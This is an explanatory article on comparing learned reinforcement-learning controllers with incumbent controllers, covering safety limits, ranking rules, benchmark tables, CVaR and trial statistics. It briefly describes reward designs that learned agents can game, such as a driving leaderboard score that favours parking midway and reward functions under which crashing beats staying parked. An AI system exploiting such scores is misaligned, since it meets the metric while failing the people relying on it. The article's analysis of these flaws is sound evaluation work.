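# Reporting safety and performance together when learned controllers are compared with incumbents

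## Learned controllers, incumbents and what an average can hide

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a system and sets the system's equipment in response. Thermostats, autopilots and the software that runs a refinery are all controllers. Engineers have traditionally written controllers by hand, as rules or as formulas with a few adjustable numbers. A learned controller instead gets its behaviour from fitting recorded data or from trial and error. Researchers and companies now propose learned controllers for buildings, factories, drones and communication networks.

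A proposal of this kind normally rests on a comparison of the learned controller with the incumbent (the controller in use before it) or with another baseline, which may be weaker or stronger than the incumbent. The headline result tends to be an average, such as energy saved over a season. But plants also have limits on temperatures, pressures or distances, and two controllers with the same average can differ widely in how well they stay within them. Deciding what to report besides the average therefore involves safety, statistics and, less obviously, how hard anyone tried to make the incumbent perform well.

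### A chiller plant and four ways to run it

Many large buildings cool their air with chilled water, which comes back from the building warm. A chiller, which is a large refrigeration machine, moves the heat into a second loop of water that runs through outdoor cooling towers, where evaporation carries the heat off. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe the control task as choosing how many chillers, towers and pumps run, and choosing the setpoints, which are the target temperatures and flows that each machine tries to hold. The choices interact. Colder water from the towers takes more fan power but lets the chillers work less, and the best balance shifts with the weather and the cooling load. Suppose the chilled water leaving the plant must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C), because warmer water would leave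 the rooms hot and damp. Colder water takes more electricity to make, so the operation that uses the least electricity is often right at the limit.

Closest to the machinery is PID control (proportional-integral-derivative). A PID loop takes the error *e*, the gap between setpoint and measurement, and computes a valve position or fan speed *u* from three terms:

$$u(t) = K_p\, e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\xi)\, d\xi + K_d\, \frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

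The proportional term responds to the present error but, used alone, leaves the loop slightly off target. The integral term removes that offset by growing while an error persists, and the derivative term damps overshoot. Performance then depends on the three gains. According to Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, technicians in buildings mostly leave the derivative term off and find the other gains by trial and error. They raise the proportional gain until the loop oscillates, then reduce it to about half, so the outcome depends on the technician. Other settings matter too. If the loop stays active overnight while the plant is off, the integral term accumulates for hours and the morning start overshoots, unless someone has disabled the loop for the night or added a standard protection.

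Most chiller plants use rule-based control above the PID loops. The simplest form is an on/off thermostat, which has a gap between its two switching temperatures so that the equipment doesn't switch on and off rapidly. A whole plant's rules form a program called the sequence of operations, which switches machines on and off and supplies setpoints to the PID loops. Engineers write it from experience and basic physics. Anyone can read the rules, and a rule can enforce a limit directly, such as starting another chiller when the supply water passes 44°F. But nobody can write a rule for every mix of weather and load, so a sequence may keep the tower water at one fixed temperature all year. In this plant, the sequence of operations is the incumbent, and the PID loops stay in place whichever controller supplies their setpoints.

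Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the rules with repeated planning. As the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, the controller measures the state, uses a model of the system to compute the best sequence of inputs over a fixed horizon, applies only the first input, then measures and plans again. With a weather forecast and a day-long horizon, an MPC controller can cool the building ahead of a hot afternoon. Much of the method's appeal is that limits such as the 45°F ceiling enter the planning problem as explicit constraints. A plan that meets those constraints keeps the plant within them only as far as the model is accurate, and somebody has to build that model and keep it up to date.

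Reinforcement learning (RL) produces a policy, a mapping from measurements to actions, by trial and error. In the design of Luo and colleagues the policy takes in 50 measurements every five minutes and sets 12 quantities, and the reward for each step is the negative of the energy that the plant used in it. The total reward over a run, often with later rewards discounted, is the return:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t, \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1$$

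Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, using trials in a simulator or on the real plant, and sometimes recorded data. Trial and error requires some exploration, which means taking actions whose effects are still uncertain. Luo and colleagues restrict this exploration. Their controller predicts energy use and future sensor readings for each candidate action, discards candidates whose predicted readings break a limit, and picks from the rest. It can guarantee limits on its own actions, such as a permitted range for a setpoint, but limits on later sensor readings hold only if the predictions are right. When no permitted action remains, or a violation exceeds the tolerance, control returns to the sequence of operations, which also serves as the fallback controller.

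### The constrained decision problem

RL in its basic form has a single score, so the obvious way to add a limit is to subtract a penalty for breaking it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against relying on this, because with a penalty of 100 for a collision, a policy may still collide if doing so raises its expected reward elsewhere by more than 100. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. The policy will be unsafe if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large.

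Their alternative is to keep the two quantities apart, in what the field calls a constrained Markov decision process. Each step produces a reward $r_t$ and, separately, a safety cost $c_t$. In the chiller plant $c_t$ could equal 1 if the supply water was above 45°F during the step and 0 otherwise. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total safety cost over a run. The problem is then

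$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected safety cost is at most *d*. People choose the cost limit *d*. A day has 288 five-minute steps, so *d* = 3 permits an average of fifteen minutes a day above the ceiling. Reducing the safety cost further below *d* brings no benefit in this formulation. That fits many engineering requirements, but it is a choice, as is the definition of the cost. A 0-or-1 cost treats half a degree above the ceiling the same as ten degrees, while a cost measured in degrees above the ceiling would distinguish them. Plants with several limits can have several costs, each with its own *d*, and any rule for ranking controllers on safety and performance has to start from such separate measurements.

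### Limits on an average, on a probability and on every step

The condition $J_c(\pi) \le d$ restricts an average. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set it beside stricter and merely different conditions. One caps the probability that a run contains any violation at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi[\,c_t > 0 \text{ for some } t\,] \le \xi$$

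Another requires every step to stay within the limit with probability one. Three imaginary chiller controllers show how much these requirements differ when each run lasts a day.

| Behaviour of the supply water | Average: at most 3 violating steps a day | Probability: a violation on at most 5% of days | Every step: no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too warm for 15 minutes every day | Met | Broken | Broken |
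| Too warm for 7.5 hours on one day in 30 | Met | Met | Broken |
| Too warm for 5 minutes on one day in 10 | Met | Broken | Broken |

The controller with the 7.5-hour failure meets the probability limit, but the one that strays for five minutes every ten days does not, because the limit depends only on how often bad days occur, regardless of their severity. All three controllers meet the condition on the average. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that neither condition can replace the other. However, the probability of at least one violating step can never exceed the expected number of violating steps, so capping the expected number at 0.05 enforces the 5% limit but also excludes some controllers that would have met it.

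Probability limits need a stated period as well. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) set theirs for each time step in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*. If the limit allowed a 1% chance of breaking the ceiling at each step, a plant that just met it would have a violation on about 94% of days, assuming the steps were independent. Bloor and colleagues also note that limits in expectation are typically insufficient for most engineering systems.

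A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how an average can hide high damage in individual runs. At each step a controller can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. If expected damage may be at most 5, an optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. Its average damage is exactly 5, but about a sixth of runs end with no damage and roughly 13% end with more than 10. If instead every run must keep damage to 5 or less, the optimal policy goes left five times and then ends the run, earning the same average return as the first policy.

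Averages over runs can also hide problems that become predictable partway through a run. Gan and Mandal (2026) point out in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that a policy can meet its limit from the starting state and still behave unacceptably after certain histories, because low-cost runs offset high-cost ones. For example, a chiller controller might do well on ordinary days but be almost certain to fail once a heatwave has begun. Their stricter condition limits the expected future cost after every history that can occur, as well as from the starting state.

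The right condition depends on the harm. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a proposal for training under hard limits, notes that most work on safe RL uses positive cost limits, such as 25, and argues that no amount of catastrophic failure is meaningfully acceptable. Setting *d* = 0 rules out violations in principle, because costs cannot be negative and so average zero only if every cost is zero. A system will often need several conditions together. For a drone, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists collision avoidance at every step, a statistical limit on communication delay over a window, and a battery reserve for the whole mission.

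### What "saves 10% energy" leaves open

Suppose a company reports that its learned controller cut a chiller plant's energy use by 10%. Readers would still need to know whether the controller violated constraints, how it performed in the worst cases, how much performance suffered while it learned, and how well the baseline was tuned, because any of these could invalidate the claim.

A learned controller may save energy only because it violates operating limits. If it lets the supply water drift to 47°F every afternoon, the chillers draw less power, but the incumbent would also have saved energy if allowed to do the same. A useful report gives the frequency, size and duration of violations for both controllers against the same written limits. Writing down every limit is difficult, and violations of unlisted limits go uncounted. Luo and colleagues ended up with 59 limits on actions and 24 on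 sensor readings, and found that facility managers could readily recognise an unacceptable situation but struggled to list all such situations in advance.

Worst cases can outweigh the saving without showing up in the trial. Say the plant's electricity costs 400,000 euros a year, so a 10% saving is worth 40,000. If the learned controller causes one extra failure every five years, and each one shuts a clinic at a cost of 250,000 euros, the expected loss is 50,000 a year, which is more than the saving. A three-month trial has only about a one-in-twenty chance of containing such a failure. Measures such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome within the worst few percent of runs, cover these worst cases, but estimating them requires data from those runs.

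A figure that starts after training also omits the extra energy used during training. If the controller uses 30% more energy than the incumbent for its first eight weeks, it needs another 24 weeks at a 10% saving to break even, which may be longer than the cooling season. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) lists occupant discomfort and equipment strain among the other risks of exploring in a live building. Training in a simulator avoids those risks, but someone must build an accurate simulator of that building, and the labour can cancel the convenience that made learning attractive. The learning phase also doesn't always have a clear end. The chiller controller of Luo and colleagues retrains daily and still explores in about 5% of its decisions.

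Last, the incumbent may have been performing badly. Henze, Kircher and Braun (2024) argue in *Why Has Advanced Commercial HVAC Control Not Yet Achieved Its Promise?* that savings in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) depend as much on the quality of the benchmark controller as on that of the new one. Filip Jorissen, a co-founder of the building-control start-up BuilTwins, told their workshop that the main driver of savings is "how bad the original control was". If a damper is stuck or the tower setpoint has not moved in years, an afternoon's repair might deliver the whole 10%. Henze and colleagues want engineers to fix such faults before the comparison starts and researchers to report the savings from repairs separately from those from the new controller.

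### Should this plant switch, and is learning better?

People who compare learned controllers with incumbents often confuse two questions. The replacement question, which the owner has to answer, is whether this new controller should replace this incumbent at this site. The method question is whether learning produces better controllers in general than the older method.

When deciding whether to replace an incumbent, an owner should compare the learned controller with whatever the site has or could cheaply get. That includes the incumbent after proper retuning, and simple rules that imitate what MPC or RL would do, an option Henze and colleagues discuss. The comparison should include installation labour, data connections and maintenance. It should also account for the incumbent's neglect if nobody is realistically going to repair it, because an owner with a poor controller and no one to tune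 it may have good reason to buy a learned one.

An engineer elsewhere would learn very little from that purchase. Answering the method question requires comparable tuning budgets, the same sensors and actuators, the same limits, and more than one plant. It also requires several seeds, the random starting points of training, since different seeds can produce very different controllers. Conversely, RL could beat rules on average across a hundred simulated plants and still be the wrong choice for a building whose incumbent is already excellent.

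Preparation can change which of the two questions a comparison answers. Luo and colleagues retuned the sequence of operations at the plants they studied before the trial began. This made the baseline stronger than the controller the sites had been using, and so a fairer comparison for the learning method. An owner who compared the new energy bills with the old ones would therefore see two improvements mixed together, one of them from retuning alone.

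The names of the methods can mislead, because the boundary between MPC and model-based RL is, as Mulayim and colleagues put it, blurry. Their own experiment is an example. Their RL controller solves an MPC planning problem at every step, using the same simple thermal model of the house as the competing MPC controller. It differs mainly in how it fits the model and the planning weights to data, and in updating both during operation, whereas the MPC controller keeps its thermal model fixed and adjusts only the weight on comfort. Mulayim and colleagues restrict their estimates to the two variants they deployed. A win for either would be evidence about those design choices in that house, and much weaker evidence about RL and MPC in general.

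## Rules for ranking controllers on performance and safety

One controller may save more energy while another breaks the limits less often. Measuring return and safety cost separately shows this conflict but doesn't settle which controller to pick or how to rank them. Four rules are commonly used to decide, and they can produce different winners from the same data. Each rule also requires a choice that the data cannot determine, such as a weight, a limit or a list of what to measure.

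### Four rules

Write *R* for a controller's return and *V* for its violation, the amount by which its average safety cost exceeds the cost limit:

$$V = \max(0,\; J_c - d)$$

A composite score subtracts the violation, multiplied by a weight *w*, from the return. The highest score wins.

$$S_w = R - wV$$

The weight is an exchange rate. It sets how much return one unit of violation is worth.

A safety-first rule ranks every controller within the limit above every controller over it, whatever their returns:

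$$A \succ B \quad \text{if} \quad J_c(A) \le d < J_c(B)$$

This rule does not specify how to order two controllers on the same side of the limit. The simplest addition is to prefer the one with the higher return. If no controller meets the limit, the rule has no winner.

Dominance requires a controller to be at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Ray and colleagues apply it to controllers that have met the limit and trained for equally many steps. Their two measures are return and the cost rate $\rho_c$, which covers unsafe events during training:

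$$A \succ B \quad \text{if} \quad R(A) \ge R(B),\;\; \rho_c(A) \le \rho_c(B),\;\; \text{and at least one is strict}$$

Dominance needs no weight, but it often gives no verdict, because the controller with the higher return also has the higher cost.

The controllers that no other controller dominates form the Pareto set. To choose among them, an evaluator can try a whole range of weights and see which controller wins where. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, a benchmark of industrial planning and scheduling problems, do this after rescaling reward and violation to run from 0 to 1 within each problem:

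$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde{R} - (1-\alpha)\tilde{C}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Under this rule, the best performer is the algorithm with the best score at the largest share of 101 evenly spaced values of α. Each α above zero corresponds to an ordinary composite score with weight *w* = (1 − α)/α, so α = 0.5 gives *w* = 1.

### The 2019 Safety Gym results under each rule

Safety Gym is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues trained five RL algorithms on 18 of these tasks, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps in a run of 1,000. PPO and TRPO ignore unsafe steps. Their Lagrangian versions subtract a penalty for them, whose weight rises during training while the number of unsafe steps is above the limit and falls while it is below. CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at each update.

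Ray and colleagues divided each result by PPO's result on the same task and averaged over tasks and seeds, so PPO scores 1.0 throughout. The last three columns below add composite scores for three weights.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate | Score, *w* = 0.5 | Score, *w* = 0.7 | Score, *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
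| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 | **0.53** | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.32 | 0.32 | **0.31** |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.49 | **0.37** | 0.19 |

These historical figures are useful for arithmetic but are a poor guide to which algorithm to use now. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per task, tuned the settings by hand, and warned against reading the results as the best each method could do. Later benchmarks have tested many more methods.

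The composite winner changes where two scores cross. TRPO and CPO tie when

$$1.094 - 1.132w = 0.784 - 0.593w, \qquad w = \frac{0.310}{0.539} \approx 0.58$$

CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian tie at *w* = 0.453/0.575 ≈ 0.79. TRPO therefore wins for weights below about 0.58, CPO wins from there to about 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian wins above that. Someone who wanted any one of the three to win could choose a weight that produces that result and would not look unusual in a paper.

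No weighting of return against violation ranks PPO first, although no other algorithm beats it on both. TRPO has a higher return but more violation, and CPO has less violation but a lower return. On a plot of return against violation, the straight line from CPO to TRPO passes slightly above PPO, at a return of about 1.02 where PPO has 1.0. PPO is therefore never selected, because a weighted sum cannot select a point below a line joining two other algorithms. A rule that maximises return subject to a cap on violation can select such a point, and with a cap of exactly 1.0 it would select PPO.

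Under the safety-first rule, the result depends on what counts as meeting the limit. Ray and colleagues ask for an average violation of zero, or "within noise of zero". A violation cannot be negative, so runs well inside the limit do not offset runs outside it, and an average of 0.018 means some runs exceeded it. If the average must be exactly zero, all five algorithms fail. If 0.018 and 0.026 both count as noise, the two Lagrangian methods pass and the other three rank below them. Three seeds are hardly enough to settle whether they do.

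Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other when cost rate is included. TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return (0.331 against 0.24) but also the higher cost rate (0.265 against 0.245). An evaluator who leaves out cost rate would conclude that TRPO-Lagrangian dominates, since it is better on both return and final violation. Adding a measure can remove dominance but cannot create it, unless the two controllers were tied on every other measure. Studies that report many measures will therefore find few dominant controllers, and a claim of dominance may result from measuring too little.

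The ranking also depends on the choice of tasks. Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six tasks to researchers with little computing power. On that subset TRPO-Lagrangian does dominate PPO-Lagrangian, but only because its cost rate is 0.001 lower (0.322 against 0.323). On the six tasks that use the simplest robot, a composite score with *w* = 1 ranks CPO first, whereas over all 18 tasks the same weight ranks TRPO-Lagrangian first.

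### The case for keeping safety out of the reward

Ray and colleagues argue for separate measures partly because a designer cannot work out the right penalty weight from a safety requirement before training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, illustrate the problem. In one test, they required a classifier, a program that sorts data into two classes, to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a Lagrangian method, which adjusts its own weight, and 15 of them reached the target. At the target the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer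 search might have found a fixed weight that worked, and a classifier is much simpler than a plant. But the difficulty is general, because what a weight means depends on the scales of the two quantities it connects.

Part of this argument applies only to training. A designer who picks a bad weight has to train again, but an evaluator with finished controllers can recompute a composite score for a thousand weights in a second. Two other points matter more for ranking.

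Ray and colleagues say a safety requirement has a saturation point, below which reducing the safety cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A composite score that penalises the whole safety cost would still reward reductions below that point and could rank an overcautious controller first. Penalising only *V*, the excess over a cost limit, avoids this, but the score then includes that limit as well as a weight.

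Stated limits also make designers more accountable than weights do. If a designer relaxes a limit from 25 to 40, readers can see the change and object. Lowering a weight from 0.8 to 0.5 may relax the requirement just as much, but Ramirez and colleagues point out that it can look like routine tuning.

Composite scores can also create incentives that nobody intended. The public leaderboard for CARLA, a driving simulator, used to multiply the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for every infraction:

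$$\text{score} = (\text{percentage completed}) \times \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type *j*, and each factor $p_j$ is at most 1. If the factor for hitting another vehicle is 0.6, a car that drives half the route cleanly and then parks scores 50, while a car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. A table with separate columns for route completion and collisions would have shown this problem at once. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) works out when the score peaks before the end of the route and proposes a formula that removes the advantage of stopping after a kilometre. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), version 2.1 of the leaderboard has a new penalty formula that strongly encourages finishing the route.

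### The case for a single number

Choosing between controllers means weighing performance against safety, even if the weight is never stated. An owner who turns down a saving of 40,000 euros a year to avoid ten violations has valued avoiding each one at 4,000 euros or more. A limit on violations also implies a weighting, but one that fits few real harms, because it gives an extra violation no weight just below the limit and lets no saving compensate for one just above it.

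This argument has a formal version. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that maximising the expected total of a single reward, suitably discounted, reproduces a person's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom is independence: someone who prefers A to B should still prefer A when a coin toss might replace their choice with C. Ranking controllers within a limit above controllers over it can break this axiom. In a chiller version of the paper's example, the limit is an average of 3 violating steps a day.

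| Option | Energy saved | Violating steps a day | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 2 | Yes |
| B | 10% | 4 | No |
| C, the incumbent | 0% | 0 | Yes |
| Coin toss each day between A and C | 2.5% | 1 | Yes |
| Coin toss each day between B and C | 5% | 2 | Yes |

The safety-first rule ranks A above B. When each is mixed with the incumbent, both mixtures are within the limit, and the one containing B ranks higher because it saves more. An owner could therefore get B approved by running it every other day. Whether this is a flaw depends on where the limit comes from. The limit looks arbitrary as a description of how much harm the owner minds. But if it is a permit condition, the owner has to meet it anyway, and halving the exposure does halve the violations.

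For driving, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, suggest expressing everything in money, so that the parts can be added without further weights. Government agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life.

The same study also has the best evidence of how badly people choose weights when they do it informally. Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. In seven of the nine they could evaluate, a trip that ended in a crash halfway earned more than leaving the car parked. They also computed each function's indifference point, the probability of success *p* at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

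$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

With 100 points for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −100 for a crash, *p* is 0.5, so a car that crashes on just under half its trips would score better on average than one that stays parked. Lowering *p* to one crash in 100,000 trips takes a penalty of about 10 million points. None of the nine functions required a lower crash rate than the one roughly estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US, though one function was for a racing game. All eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had chosen their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

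This finding supports both sides, because it shows that composite scores used in practice contain absurd trade-offs and that a short calculation reveals them if the weights are published. Anyone who reports a composite score for a plant could do the same calculation and state how much energy saving would offset one hour above the temperature limit.

Some preferences cannot be represented by a single number. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any probability of it makes an option worse than every safe option. They prove that such preferences require two numbers. The probability of avoiding the disaster is compared first, and return matters only in a tie. Unlike a cost limit, this ordering satisfies independence. It also has no saturation point, so a controller whose probability of avoiding the disaster is one in a billion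 higher ranks above one that halves energy use. Since two estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, return would hardly ever affect the ranking.

### Constraints can be wrong too

Critics of constrained RL object that it only moves the risk of a design error from the reward to the safety constraint. The designer might leave out a hazard or measure the wrong thing, and the controller would then satisfy the constraint and still do harm.

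Ray and colleagues reply that the usual remedy, learning what people want from their demonstrations or judgements, is compatible with constraints, because researchers can learn a safety cost from such data just as they learn a reward. They also conjecture that dividing the specification into things to do and things to avoid makes it easier to learn and reuse. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is assembling, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next. The paper does not test this conjecture, and even if it is right, someone still has to notice a missing hazard before it can be added to the specification.

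If a study comparing controllers publishes return and each kind of violation separately, a reader who thinks a limit was wrong can often apply a different one to the same results. A reader who has only a composite score cannot do this, because the separate results cannot be recovered from it.

A safety cost reported separately from reward can still contain weights. In SafeOR-Gym's industrial compressor maintenance problem, the single safety cost adds penalties for overdue maintenance, premature maintenance, interrupted repairs, running a machine under repair and missing the day's demand, each weighted by a coefficient that the benchmark's designers set. Safety Gym's aggregate cost avoids coefficients by recording only whether any unsafe event occurred in a step, so knocking over a vase counts the same as hitting a moving object.

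### How the limit picks the winner

A fair argument for constraints is that a limit has units and often comes from a regulation or an equipment manual. Limits in benchmarks usually have no such outside source. Ray and colleagues left the threshold out of Safety Gym's task definitions because they regard it as a decision for the human designer, and then used 25 for all their own experiments. Ramanujam and colleagues also used 25, for problems whose safety costs measure entirely different things.

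Their results show how much the ranking depends on that number. The table applies the safety-first rule, breaking ties by reward, to two of their scheduling problems. Rewards are negative because they represent operating costs. FOCOPS is another constrained RL algorithm.

| Problem | Limit | Winner | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching five power generators on and off over a day | 25 | TRPO-Lagrangian | −218,334 | 9.19 |
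| | 5 | FOCOPS | −220,312 | 0 |
| Compressor maintenance with random failures | 25 | TRPO-Lagrangian | −1,217 | 21.35 |
| | 10 | CPO | −1,240 | 7.88 |

For the generators, the winner changes when the limit passes 9.19. Under a composite score of the same raw figures, it changes when the weight passes 1,978/9.19, or about 215 units of operating cost per unit of safety cost. The choice of limit or weight can therefore decide the ranking, and a study that tried several limits before settling on one would have as much freedom to influence the result as a study that tried several weights.

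The winner in the Safety Gym table also depends on how much violation an evaluator tolerates. TRPO-Lagrangian wins for tolerances from 0.018 up to 0.593, then CPO up to 1.0, PPO up to 1.132, and TRPO beyond that. Varying the tolerance produces four winners, compared with three for varying the weight.

Changing a limit after training also makes the comparison unfair. A constrained method trained with a limit of 25 is allowed to reach 25, and it might have behaved differently if trained with a limit of 5. The evaluator should therefore set the limit before training starts and explain the choice. Results at a few nearby limits still help show how fragile the ranking is.

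### What a range of weights can and cannot settle

Trying every weight seems to avoid the need to choose one. Ramanujam and colleagues adopted this procedure because a single score can obscure trade-offs. It gives a sensible result for the generators, where only TRPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS are in the Pareto set and FOCOPS ranks best.

In the version of the compressor problem without random failures, the procedure ranks two algorithms, SACLag and SACPID, joint first, although both have a safety cost of 11,461 against a limit of 25. TRPO-Lagrangian, with a cost of 19.85, is the only one of the eight algorithms within the limit, so a safety-first rule would rank it first.

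If the best and worst of the eight algorithms set the ends of each 0-to-1 scale, TRPO-Lagrangian wins for α up to about 0.36, FOCOPS from there to 0.60, and the two extreme algorithms from 0.60 to 1. The two extreme algorithms take the largest share, about 40% of the range, because values of α near 1 give safety almost no weight but count as much as any others. Weighting all values of α equally is itself a judgement about which trade-offs are plausible. Ramanujam and colleagues warn that their normalisation can shrink large differences in violation and so favour algorithms with high rewards. They also report separately how often each algorithm met the limit.

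Normalisation can also make the ranking of two controllers depend on which others are included. On the same assumption, FOCOPS beats TRPO-Lagrangian in the generator problem for α up to 0.91. P3O has the same safety cost as FOCOPS and more than twice the operating cost, so nobody would choose it. Yet removing it shrinks the reward scale and lowers the crossing point to 0.78. Scales based on fixed physical or financial quantities don't have this problem.

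Safety regulators have long combined limits with weights. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes three regions of risk. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable. In its advice on cost-benefit analysis, HSE tells companies to weigh the cost of a safety measure against the reduction in risk, but it deliberately favours safety by telling them to adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate.

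A ranking of controllers could follow the same pattern: reject any controller whose safety cost is above an upper limit, give no credit for reductions below a lower limit, and apply a published weight in between. If the limits for the generators are 25 and 5, TRPO-Lagrangian is 4.19 above the lower limit. It costs 1,978 less to run than FOCOPS, so it ranks higher only if the owner values a unit of safety cost at less than about 472.

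## Rare violations and worst cases: what limited data can show

A cost limit or a composite score is easy to apply once each controller's safety cost is known, but in practice an evaluator has to estimate that cost from a few months of operation or a few training runs. Energy use is fairly easy to estimate because every day provides data on it. Violations are harder to estimate because most days have none, and the worst day of a three-month trial may be much milder than the worst day of the next ten years.

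### Value at risk and CVaR

Suppose two chiller controllers each run for 100 days, and an engineer records discomfort in degree-hours, the degrees above the comfort limit multiplied by the hours spent above it. Controller A produces 1 degree-hour every day. Controller B produces none on 95 days and 20 on each of the other five. Both average 1 degree-hour a day, but occupants would hardly notice A, while on each of B's bad days the building could be four degrees too warm for five hours.

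Two measures from finance describe the bad days. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest amount that the daily cost *Z* exceeds on at most a fraction α of days:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : \mathbb{P}(Z > z) \le \alpha\}$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction α of days:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

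| Measure, in degree-hours | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Average day | 1 | 1 |
| VaR at the 10% level | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of days | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of days | 1 | 20 |

VaR makes B look better than A because it ignores how bad the worst days are, as does a limit on the probability of a violation. CVaR takes the severity of those days into account.

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) defines CVaR as the average of all outcomes at or above VaR. This equals the average of the worst 5% when outcomes vary continuously, but safety costs are often tied at zero on many days. B's VaR at the 5% level is 0, so averaging everything at or above it includes all 100 days and gives 1 instead of 20. Some authors also write 95% where others write 5%. Describing the figure in words, as the average of the worst five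 days in 100, is safer.

CVaR takes more data to estimate than an average. If one of B's bad days had reached 40 degree-hours instead of 20, the overall average would have risen from 1 to 1.2, but the worst-5% average would have risen from 20 to 24. A short trial can also miss the bad days. If each of B's days independently has a 5% chance of being bad, a 30-day trial has a 21% chance of containing no bad days, which would make B's estimated CVaR zero.

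### What a clean record shows

Suppose a learned controller finishes its trial without a single violation. Let *p* be the probability of a violation on any one day, and assume for now that *p* never changes and that days are independent. The probability of *n* clean days in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which so long a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

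$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if a trial of n days has no violations, the 95% upper bound on the daily violation rate is about 3/n. After 90 clean days, the bound is about 3.3% of days, or 12 a year. Three months without a violation therefore can't rule out a rate of one a month, which a site manager who hears "no violations in three months" would probably not consider. If the trial had contained one violation, the 3 in the formula would be about 4.7, and with two it would be 6.3.

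The same calculation gives the trial length needed. If the incumbent is known to have 4 violations a year, a trial without violations shows that the learned controller has a lower rate once 3 divided by the trial's length in years falls below 4, which takes about nine months. Even a controller that halves the rate, to 2 a year, has only a 22% chance of going nine months without a violation.

Many sites have no reliable log of past violations, so the evaluator has to count them for both controllers during the trial. If both controllers run for the same time and have the same true violation rate, each violation is equally likely to fall on either one. If four violations occur, the chance that all of them fall on the incumbent is 1/16, or about 6%. With five, it is 1/32, or about 3%. A clean record for the learned controller is therefore convincing at the 5% level only if the incumbent has had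 at least five violations. If the incumbent has four violations a year, reaching five takes about 15 months of operation on average, and the learned controller must then run for the same length of time.

### When bad days come together

Violations tend to cluster because their causes can persist. A heatwave may last a week, and a fouled cooling tower stays fouled until somebody cleans it. The rule of three assumes independent trials, so clustering changes what the bound refers to.

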